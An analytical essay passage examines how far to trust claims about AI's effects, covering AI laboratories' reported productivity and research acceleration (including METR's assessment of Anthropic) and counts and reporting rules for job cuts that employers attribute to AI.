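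Later that month, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation before workplaces introduce AI tools. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of the committee's recommendations are law yet. Earlier consultation might have helped at Commonwealth Bank, where the voice bot came before the job cuts. At Qantas, many of the jobs will have moved to India before any new AI tool is introduced, so a rule that also covered outsourcing contracts would be more useful there.

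## AI laboratories' claims about their own productivity

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers also make claims about how much AI helps their own staff. These claims matter more to AI forecasters than those of a bank or an airline, because if AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and may speed up the research again. Researchers call the end point recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. A capability that a forecaster expects in six years at the old pace of progress would arrive in three if the pace has doubled, or in about four and a half if it has risen by only 30%.

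AI laboratories sell AI, so claims that it makes their own engineers more productive advertise their products, much as Salesforce's claims about its support team did. The laboratories also have reason to understate these gains, because the prospect of self-improving AI alarms governments and the public.

### What a share of code measures

The most common claim is about the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guessed that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase as of May 2026.

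The three figures measure different things. Pichai was referring to new code, while Nadella's words, taken literally, include code that Microsoft's engineers wrote decades ago, which is probably a much bigger claim than he meant to make. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is more useful because it covers only code that went into production. It is probably a little low, since Anthropic can't trace every line.

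Even if AI does write 90% of a laboratory's code, that does not mean its engineers produce ten times as much. Suppose a new feature takes an engineer 40 hours, with 16 spent writing code and 24 spent deciding what to build, testing and attending meetings. An AI tool writes 90% of the lines, which cuts the writing to 1.6 hours, but the engineer spends four hours instructing the tool and checking its work. The feature now takes 29.6 hours, so the engineer gets about 35% more done. If the tool wrote every line instantly and nobody had to check its work, the other 24 hours would remain and the gain would be 67%.

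The share also depends on how much code there is in total. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the remaining 10% would still be 0.8 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024. A 90% share is therefore consistent with people writing nearly as much code as before, though that probably isn't what happened, because some Anthropic staff say they have stopped writing code.

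In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In October 2025, a month after the six-month deadline, he said the 90% forecast was already true inside Anthropic. By the company's stricter count, however, the share was apparently still below 90% in May 2026. The forecast was therefore at least eight months early for Anthropic, and further off for most employers, which use AI for coding far less. Still, Claude's share of Anthropic's code had been in the low single digits in early 2025, so dismissing the forecast as sales talk would have been a larger mistake than expecting it to come true a year late.

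### From eight times the code to the pace of research

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to work out the true gain. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic formula, the gain is then the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time spent coding:

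gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The formula accounts for extra code being worth less and less when nobody has more time to think about what to do with it. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses almost twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of a researcher's time spent coding. If that share were a third, the basic formula would give 2.0 instead of 2.8.

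If a laboratory's researchers get 2.8 times as much done, its models will improve less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb that raises the researchers' gain to the power of 0.55, which turns 2.8 into about 1.8. An eightfold increase in code might therefore mean that a laboratory's models improve less than twice as fast as before.

Staff estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. People can badly misjudge how much AI affects their productivity. In an early-2025 trial that METR (2026) ran with programmers outside the laboratories, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In its survey of AI users, METR (2026) separates speed from value, because people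 use AI to do extra tasks quickly that weren't worth doing before.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes made its service more reliable but did not save it four years of salary.

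### OpenAI's count of finished research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measures the work more directly. It estimates how often the company's AI agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the 46% covers only delegated tasks, not all research work. Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding jobs for inference (running a finished model for its users).

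*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, explains how OpenAI judges such tasks. The tasks come from researchers' real sessions with coding agents, which makes them more relevant than a benchmark. OpenAI groups them by the estimated time a person would take, and another AI system decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If it did the same in November, the success rate it reported could be too high. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks were unclear and agents succeeded at 28 of the other 60, OpenAI would report 47%. The true rate would be 28% if all the unclear tasks had failed.

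The overall success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI noted in September that agents were doing much more monitoring of runs, the work they are best at. In a hypothetical case where monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, with success steady at 79% for monitoring and 25% for everything else, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any agent getting better. The change in mix probably doesn't explain all of the real improvement, since OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating harder work and that success had risen at several levels of difficulty. Publishing the March and October success rates for each type of work would show whether agents got better at each one.

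Even if accurate, a 46% success rate does not mean that agents do nearly half the work. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work on a task that takes three hours by hand, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The task then takes just under two hours on average, a saving of 35%. At March's 23% success rate, the saving would have been 12%, so doubling the success rate nearly triples the time saved. The real saving could be higher, because a failed attempt may still be useful, or lower if the researcher misses a mistake.

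OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed more than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours when they worked without help. Both statements can be true because the definition allows for human direction. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. But OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, so the announcement provides little evidence beyond the success rates.

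The September post also put agents' running time at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure can't be read as a full-time equivalent, because an agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing still counts as having worked a day. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

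The September post also reports, less prominently, that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. One team had stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. This may be better evidence, because researchers have no public-relations reason to stop asking colleagues for help. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions, so agents were probably answering many of them.

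### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let an outside organization, METR, examine its evidence. Between August and October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It neither requested nor received access to unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the findings came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

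In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear goals that make results easy to check. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. A capability that was six years away at the old pace would take two years at the higher figure and more than four and a half at the lower.

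The main published evidence is an index that combines Anthropic models' scores on many benchmarks. It rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

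METR tried to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. One Anthropic employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Epoch AI, a research group that works from public data, links much of the recent acceleration across the industry to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If so, without that help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

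The result is close to the 1.8 that follows from Kwa's calculation, although the two have different baselines. Kwa compares Anthropic with a laboratory whose researchers have no coding agents, while METR's earlier period includes months when they already had some. The figures available for Anthropic in 2026 vary by a factor of six:

| Measure | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's average estimate of their own speed-up in informal polls, October | 12 | Working without AI |
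| Code merged per engineer, second quarter | 8 | 2024 |
| Median staff estimate of own output, March | 4 | Working without AI |
| Kwa's central estimate of output per researcher, July | About 2.5 | Before coding agents |
| METR's estimate of the pace of model improvement, October | About 2 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

These figures could all be right, but only METR's measures how fast the models are improving. A forecaster who used the eightfold figure in a model of AI progress would be off by a factor of about four.

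### The August report that understated the acceleration

Anthropic has also published a figure that was probably too low. In the public version of an August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below 2 in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

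The public statement was technically accurate, since 1.97 is below 2. But the uncertainty was far larger than the gap of 0.03, and a reader of the public version could reasonably have assumed that the figure was 1.3 or 1.5. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

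In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about risk. METR considered a staff survey in that report weak evidence because of its small sample and how the questions were framed, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone in August. It gave METR the private report, and Amodei warned publicly in September that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Careful outsiders made larger errors in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, a company that has attached consequences to a threshold has an incentive to report a figure just below it. Employers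 who leave New York's automation box blank may have a similar incentive.

AI laboratories' claims about their own productivity can be too low as well as too high, so readers can't correct them all by reducing them. In mid-2026, Anthropic highlighted an eightfold rise in code in a post for the general public, which exaggerated the effect on research. In a report about risk, it highlighted a less than twofold speed-up, which was probably an understatement. Forecasters of AI progress need to greatly reduce claims about what AI tools do for engineers, but they may need to adjust upwards a claim that progress has not yet reached a safety threshold, especially when the company gives no range.

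### What outside access adds

METR's assessment deserves more weight than a statement by Anthropic alone, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and published a finding that embarrassed the company. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, telling METR that the details could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

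The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the benchmark index and its wide range of possible values, and can dispute the method, but they cannot see Anthropic's analysis of what might slow research down or some of the evidence METR used to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

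Financial auditors also see confidential records and publish only an opinion. Investors can use that opinion because accounting standards define what auditors must check, and because auditors can be sued for serious errors. No comparable standard defines how to measure the pace of AI research. METR's team did not agree unanimously on its main conclusion, and another evaluator given the same access might have estimated 1.4 or 2.5.

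Much of the secrecy could be temporary. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who see only released models have incomplete data. If Anthropic waited a year or so and then published those models' scores and the dates staff began using them, rivals would gain little and other researchers could check whether METR was right.

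## Counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the best-known count of US job cuts that employers attribute to AI, a monthly tally based on the employers' own claims. Nobody examines the internal records of every employer that announces job cuts, as METR could with Anthropic's.

### How Challenger compiles the count

Each month Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. It does not verify the reasons, and announced cuts don't always turn into job losses, as Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes.

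The exchange operator CME Group, which lists Challenger's count in its economic calendar, says the count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Challenger must also use other sources, because its November 2026 report covers a plan that Procter & Gamble announced at an investor conference. CME Group also warns that the count combines cuts planned for next month with cuts planned for years ahead, and dismissals with attrition. The count leaves out jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period, and it is not seasonally adjusted.

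Challenger does not necessarily subtract job cuts that an employer later cancels. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) lists as hiring plans 5,656 cases in which eight government agencies had withdrawn layoffs or tried to rehire people. If the firm had treated Commonwealth Bank's reversal the same way, the 45 jobs would have stayed in the AI total and also been counted as planned hires.

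### Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030

The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) shows how much one announcement can affect the count. On 19 November 2026, it said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs (manufacturing and logistics) by 2030. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that the cuts include contractors and are part of a continuing effort to lower supply-chain costs. The affected areas employ 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to Trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). The plan would therefore cut 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, or more if the 52,000 excludes contractors.

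Challenger very probably counted four years of P&G's planned cuts in November alone, and assigned them all to Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, even though many of the jobs are in other states and countries. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 to 15,790. The increases, about 14,500 and 14,400, both fall within the range for P&G's plan.

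Challenger probably also put most or all of P&G's cuts under AI, although P&G named AI as only one of several reasons. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November. If Challenger had put P&G's cuts under another reason, consumer products, insurance and technology would have supplied at most about 19,100 of these, even if every other cut in those industries was due to AI. The rest would have had to come from other industries. That is possible, but Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers were the new companies citing AI.

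Challenger seems to give each cut a single reason. Human Resources Director adds the 20,992 AI cuts to 25,107 that employers blamed on market and economic conditions, and reports that the two reasons covered 61% of the month's total. That sum would count some cuts twice if Challenger listed them under both reasons. If each cut does get only one reason, a layoff plan with four causes, including AI, could add all of its cuts to the AI figure or none, depending on which cause Challenger treats as the main one.

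If Challenger counted P&G's plan at its midpoint, 13,000 jobs, the company accounted for 62% of November's AI cuts. Other employers would then account for about 8,000, still well above the average of 2,900 a month from August to October. Spread evenly over four years, P&G's cuts would add only about 270 a month.

A count of announcements can reasonably record a plan on the day a company announces it, since nobody knows how many jobs P&G will cut in 2028. But P&G's cuts are largely anticipatory, and some may have little to do with AI. The company has been working on its supply chain for several years, and machines that pack and move goods can replace workers without using AI. Challenger's spokesman spoke of "AI and automation" together.

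### The rise since 2025

Challenger has tracked AI as a reason for job cuts since 2023 and had counted 214,218 such cuts by November 2026. Only about 17,000 of them were from 2023 and 2024. The table combines totals from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), Blumenfeld and Human Resources Director. The August-to-October figures were calculated by subtraction.

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
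|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January to July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share grew partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. They announced about 478,000 fewer cuts in total in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, a fall of 41%. More than half of that fall came from government. Challenger had counted 299,755 government cuts by September 2025, nearly all of them federal jobs affected by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, but it counted only 23,794 in the first eleven months of 2026.

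Leaving government cuts out of both years changes the comparison only a little. AI's share of the remaining cuts is about 6% for the first eleven months of 2025 and 21% for the same months of 2026. Employers really are citing AI much more often, and the number of cuts they attribute to it has risen 160%.

The monthly figures are too erratic to track what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 15,341 job cuts in March, a quarter of the month's total (Trading Economics, *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, 2026), and for 38,579 of 97,006 in May (CME Group, 2026). The count had fallen 97% by October, to 1,265, and was nearly 17 times as high in November, swings far larger than any change in how useful AI systems were.

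Large announcements explain much of the monthly variation in AI-attributed cuts. March, May and November supplied more than half of the year's AI cuts. Technology companies announced the most cuts in May, with 38,242 for all reasons. Executives also changed how they talked about AI and jobs in August, which could lower the AI figure without changing how many people they dismissed. Annualizing the May figure would give about 460,000 AI cuts, while annualizing October's would give 15,000. Even the annual total depends on a few employers. Leaving out P&G's plan, counted at its midpoint, would lower the 2026 total by 9%.

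### How the count compares with actual layoffs

Challenger's 21% is a share of announced cuts, which are a small fraction of US layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates from a monthly survey of employers that they laid off or discharged an average of roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025. At the same rate, the total for the first eleven months of 2026 would be about 18.7 million. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would be 0.8% of that total, and all 692,510 announced cuts would be 3.7%.

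Layoffs may have been somewhat lower in 2026, but they would have had to average fewer than 1.3 million a month for AI's share to reach 1%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that weekly jobless claims fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, around the time Challenger announced a 71% monthly rise in planned cuts. Even that week's claims outnumbered the job cuts that employers had attributed to AI in eleven months.

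The two kinds of figures differ so much because most layoffs are never announced. If a restaurant lets two cooks go, or a builder dismisses a crew at the end of a project, those layoffs are included in the government's estimates but not in Challenger's count. The official figures also include people fired for poor work. Challenger also counts some cuts that never become US layoffs, such as cuts abroad, jobs left empty when people retire, and planned cuts that the employer later abandons.

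Announced cuts can rise sharply while the job market stays healthy. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports that US employment grew by 165,000 in October 2026 and that unemployment was 4.1%. But these are net figures, so hiring elsewhere could hide losses to AI in some occupations. Researchers need payroll data to find such losses.

The 0.8% doesn't measure how many layoffs AI causes, since small employers may cut jobs because of AI without announcing it, and large ones may give another reason. A company that uses AI to avoid hiring 500 people cuts no jobs, so it adds nothing to Challenger's count or to the official layoff figures. Still, a headline stating that AI caused a fifth of American layoffs would be badly wrong, because the fifth is a share of 692,510 announced cuts, not of the nearly 19 million layoffs.

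### New York's question to employers

Employers report individual layoffs on New York's WARN form, and none ticked its automation box in the first year or so. In that time, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices affecting nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Giella again reported in December 2026 that there had been no notices with the box ticked, though she was describing the first year.

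The lack of positive answers is striking because New York's question is broader than the claims Challenger counts. It includes ordinary automation, which only has to have contributed to the layoffs. At Challenger's 2025 rate of about 5%, employers would have attributed nearly 1,300 of the layoffs in New York's notices to AI.

Chance could explain some of the gap, since a few large companies account for most of the cuts that employers attribute to AI. If one employer in 100 had an AI-related layoff, there would be about a 20% chance of finding none among 162 (0.99^162). At one in 50, the chance would be about 4%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the absence of yes answers unless AI-related layoffs were rare among these employers. Employers may also have been reluctant to report them.

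Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) raised the second possibility, that employers might not want to admit AI's role, before the form changed. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all left the box blank, although all three have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). However, a company can discuss AI tools without attributing layoffs to them. Amazon's answer contradicts the impression left by Galetti's October 2025 letter about AI but agrees with what Jassy told investors two days later.

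The form also makes it easy to leave the box blank. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) attributes the lack of guidance to the state changing the form but not the law behind it. Employers may also be unsure whether the question applies when AI was one of several causes. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts and relocation instead of AI. An honest employer could give one of these as the main reason without realising that a smaller contribution from AI also required ticking the box.

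New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in 2026, which would require annual reports from publicly traded companies and from businesses with more than 50 employees. According to the New York State Senate, employers would have to report how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, how many jobs it had created and how many positions they had chosen not to refill because of it. These reports would cover much of what both Challenger and the WARN form leave out. The governor, Kathy Hochul, had not signed the act as of 4 September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

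Legislators also proposed a stricter bill, the automation displacement protection act. It would make employers describe the tasks they are automating and name the supplier of the AI system, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. Inspectors could check the described tasks against the company's records, which they cannot do with a ticked box. But the penalties might lead some employers to describe an AI-related cut as an ordinary reorganisation, particularly because the bill covers only job losses caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation.

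### The federal reporting bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would cover certain companies and federal agencies (Axios, *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, 2025). They would report AI's effects on jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish a report for Congress and the public (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Besides layoffs, companies would have to report positions they left unfilled because of AI, people they hired because of it and workers they retrained (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan senators unveil bill requiring AI layoff reporting*).

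Three representatives introduced a House version in June 2026. Giella still listed the legislation as pending in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one unless both chambers pass it within weeks.

The draft that CIO Dive described asks companies to report, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many people they laid off "largely due to" AI. Unless the Labor Department defined "largely", a company could defend several different counts of the same layoffs. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 support jobs, and its planners attribute 450 to an AI assistant, 350 to falling demand and 200 to a move to a cheaper site. The company could report no AI layoffs because AI accounts for less than half of the total, 450 by treating each group of jobs separately, or 1,000 because AI was the largest single cause.

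A company that wanted to report a low number would have other options:

- It could dismiss people in March as part of a restructuring and introduce the AI system in June, when there would be no layoffs left to report.
- It could end a contract with an outsourcing firm. Klarna's assistant reduced the need for agents whom Klarna had never employed, so a rule that covered only a company's own staff would have missed them.
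- It could remove vacancies from its hiring plan before anyone recorded AI as the reason. The bill covers unfilled positions, but an official would need the earlier plan to find the missing ones.

Some companies might prefer to overstate their AI layoffs. A company that sells AI, or wants investors to think it uses AI well, could attribute ordinary cost-cutting layoffs to AI and have the claim repeated in a government report. It would gain less from this if the department published only industry totals, but then outsiders could not check individual companies' claims.

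Fox News points out that the department would need strong verification because it would rely on companies to report accurately, and that the rules might not cover smaller businesses. Officials could start by comparing each company's report with what its executives tell investors. If a chief executive credits AI with removing 4,000 jobs but the company reports none to the department, the company should have to explain the difference. Differing definitions might be the reason, as they might be for Amazon's blank box in New York, but the company would at least have to state which jobs AI had affected and when AI had begun doing the work.

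## Why companies credit AI, and what studies of their filings find

When a job cut has several causes, executives can often choose which to emphasise without lying. Crediting AI helps them with some audiences and hurts them with others.

### What a company gains by crediting AI

A company that credits AI for layoffs suggests that it will produce as much as before at a lower cost. Blaming falling sales would lead investors to expect lower profits, and blaming overhiring would often require executives to admit their own mistake. *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?* (Brady, 2026) quotes a guest at a dinner for chief executives who would "rather focus on AI than falling demand", since "at least you look ahead of the curve instead of behind it". Brady adds that linking job cuts to AI is a way of telling the remaining staff to learn the tools. Companies that sell AI, such as Salesforce and now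 Block, can also present their own smaller workforce to customers as an example.

Blaming tariffs for layoffs risks a quarrel with the government that sets them. Brady reports that President Trump threatened in January 2026 to keep Exxon Mobil out of oil projects in Venezuela after its chief executive called the country "uninvestable". That dispute wasn't about tariffs, but it gave other executives a reason to avoid criticising policy. Answering a survey carries less political risk. Resume.org, a site for building résumés, asked 1,000 US business leaders about layoffs in September 2025. Among companies planning or conducting them, 39% cited tariffs and trade policy and 35% cited AI, according to *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026* (2025). Finding out whether companies were hiding the effect of tariffs would require comparing these answers with the same companies' public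 statements.

A company can also truthfully credit AI for cuts that only free up money to spend on AI, as Atlassian did. Gartner calls such cuts to older parts of a business "repositioning." CFO Brew reports that Gartner put repositioning at 17% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 and 7% in the second, mostly at technology companies. Many of these companies then hired AI engineers and salespeople.

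### What managers reveal when they have a choice

Economists use the theory of discretionary disclosure to explain which facts managers publish when no rule requires them to. Suppose AI has saved each company between zero and £100 million, with every amount equally likely, and each company can prove its figure at no cost. Investors will assume that a silent company has saved the average for silent companies. Any company that has saved more than that average will publish its figure, which lowers the average for the rest. This repeats until only the companies with the smallest savings are silent, so investors can infer that a silent company has saved little or nothing.

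Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this no longer holds if publishing is costly, for example because it helps competitors. If publishing costs £10 million, companies that have saved less than £20 million stay silent, because investors assume that silent companies have saved £10 million on average. A company that has saved less than £20 million would have less than that left after the cost of publishing.

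In 1985 Ronald Dye studied the case where investors don't know whether the manager has any figure to publish. Suppose half of the companies have never measured their savings. A manager with a disappointing figure can then keep quiet and pass for one who has no figure. With the same range of savings, companies that have measured less than about £41 million stay silent. Out of 100 companies, 50 have no figure and have saved £50 million on average, while about 21 have a low figure and have saved £21 million on average. The average for all the silent companies is

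(50 × 50 + 21 × 21) ÷ 71 ≈ 41

so a company that has saved £41 million gains nothing by publishing.

In this example, the published savings average about £71 million, while the true average for all companies is £50 million. A reader who took the published figures as typical would overestimate AI's savings by about 40%, even though every company had told the truth.

Investors can't check a company's reason for cutting jobs, so they can't safely rely on Verrecchia and Dye's assumption that whatever a company publishes is true. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is credible only if it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo apply this to AI, arguing that language models have made it easy for any company to produce an impressive account of its technology. A company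 with a useless chatbot can credit AI for a layoff about as easily as one with an excellent chatbot, unless a regulator or court later punishes the false claim. Investors should therefore give the explanation little weight.

### How share prices react

Investors seem to give little weight, on average, to companies' claims that AI is behind their layoffs. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to layoffs attributed to AI was close to zero. More than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero, although shares of a few companies, such as Block, jumped.

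Goldman Sachs found that investors reacted negatively to a broader group of layoffs. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that investors used to welcome layoffs that companies presented as strategic restructuring and sell when companies blamed falling sales. In 2025, however, shares fell an average of 2% after layoffs with "benign" explanations, such as restructuring driven by automation. Compared with others in their industries, companies that had recently announced layoffs also had faster growth in debt, interest costs and capital spending, and slower profit growth. Goldman's analysts suspected that investors didn't believe the explanations. But investors may have believed them and sold because the companies were in poor shape.

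A count by CNBC produced more dramatic headlines but is weaker evidence. Briefs reports that CNBC followed 23 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, shares in 13 of them were below their price on the day of the announcement, by an average of about 25%. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) took this as a sign that investors no longer believed in cutting costs with AI. But if each share had an even chance of falling, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The 25% average also leaves out the other ten companies. If their shares had risen by 32.5% on average, the whole group would have broken even. Some of the price changes also cover many months of other news, such as Salesforce's 32% fall, which is measured from September 2025. The falls are somewhat more notable because the overall market was reaching record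 highs, but they are weak evidence of how investors judged the layoffs.

Despite these results, executives could still gain from crediting AI. An executive who has already decided to cut jobs has to compare how investors would react to each possible explanation. If shares would fall 2% after a layoff blamed on automation and 6% after one blamed on weak sales, automation would be the better explanation to give. Clifford doesn't report the average fall after layoffs blamed on weak sales, and Ma reports no comparison with layoffs that companies didn't attribute to AI. A better test would compare similar companies making cuts of similar size on days when they published no other results.

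Executives may also expect a larger rise in share price than companies usually get, because Block's jump was widely reported and the many flat reactions were not. Evidence on AI talk in general is mixed. Wen and Guo cite research by Boyuan Li, of the University of Florida, that found unusual short-term share returns after companies used AI keywords heavily. Ma's earlier work found that announcements of AI investment did not consistently raise share prices. Investors also have reason to doubt that layoffs raise the returns on AI. In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 80% reported workforce reductions, but the reductions were not correlated with higher returns (Angelo, 2026).

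### What managers admit in surveys

The most direct evidence that companies misuse AI as an explanation for job cuts is still Resume.org's survey of hiring managers. *The Great Turnover* (2026) reports that the survey questioned 1,000 people in December 2025. In HR Dive's wording, 59% frame cuts as AI-driven because this "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints.

The 59% figure from Resume.org's survey is not a reliable estimate of how many companies' layoff announcements are misleading about AI, and the true share could be well below it. The reported wording combines a practice with a motive, so a manager whose company emphasises AI for honest reasons might still have agreed with it. Hiring managers also don't usually write layoff announcements or know why directors approved the cuts. Resume.org sells its services to job seekers and benefits from press coverage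 of layoffs. Still, the practice is unlikely to be rare, since many managers openly described it.

Other executives say they cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, describe the survey in which 60% of executives had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* breaks this figure down into 39% who had made low to moderate cuts and 21% who had made large ones. Only 2% reported large cuts based on working AI systems, about a tenth as many as had made large cuts in anticipation.

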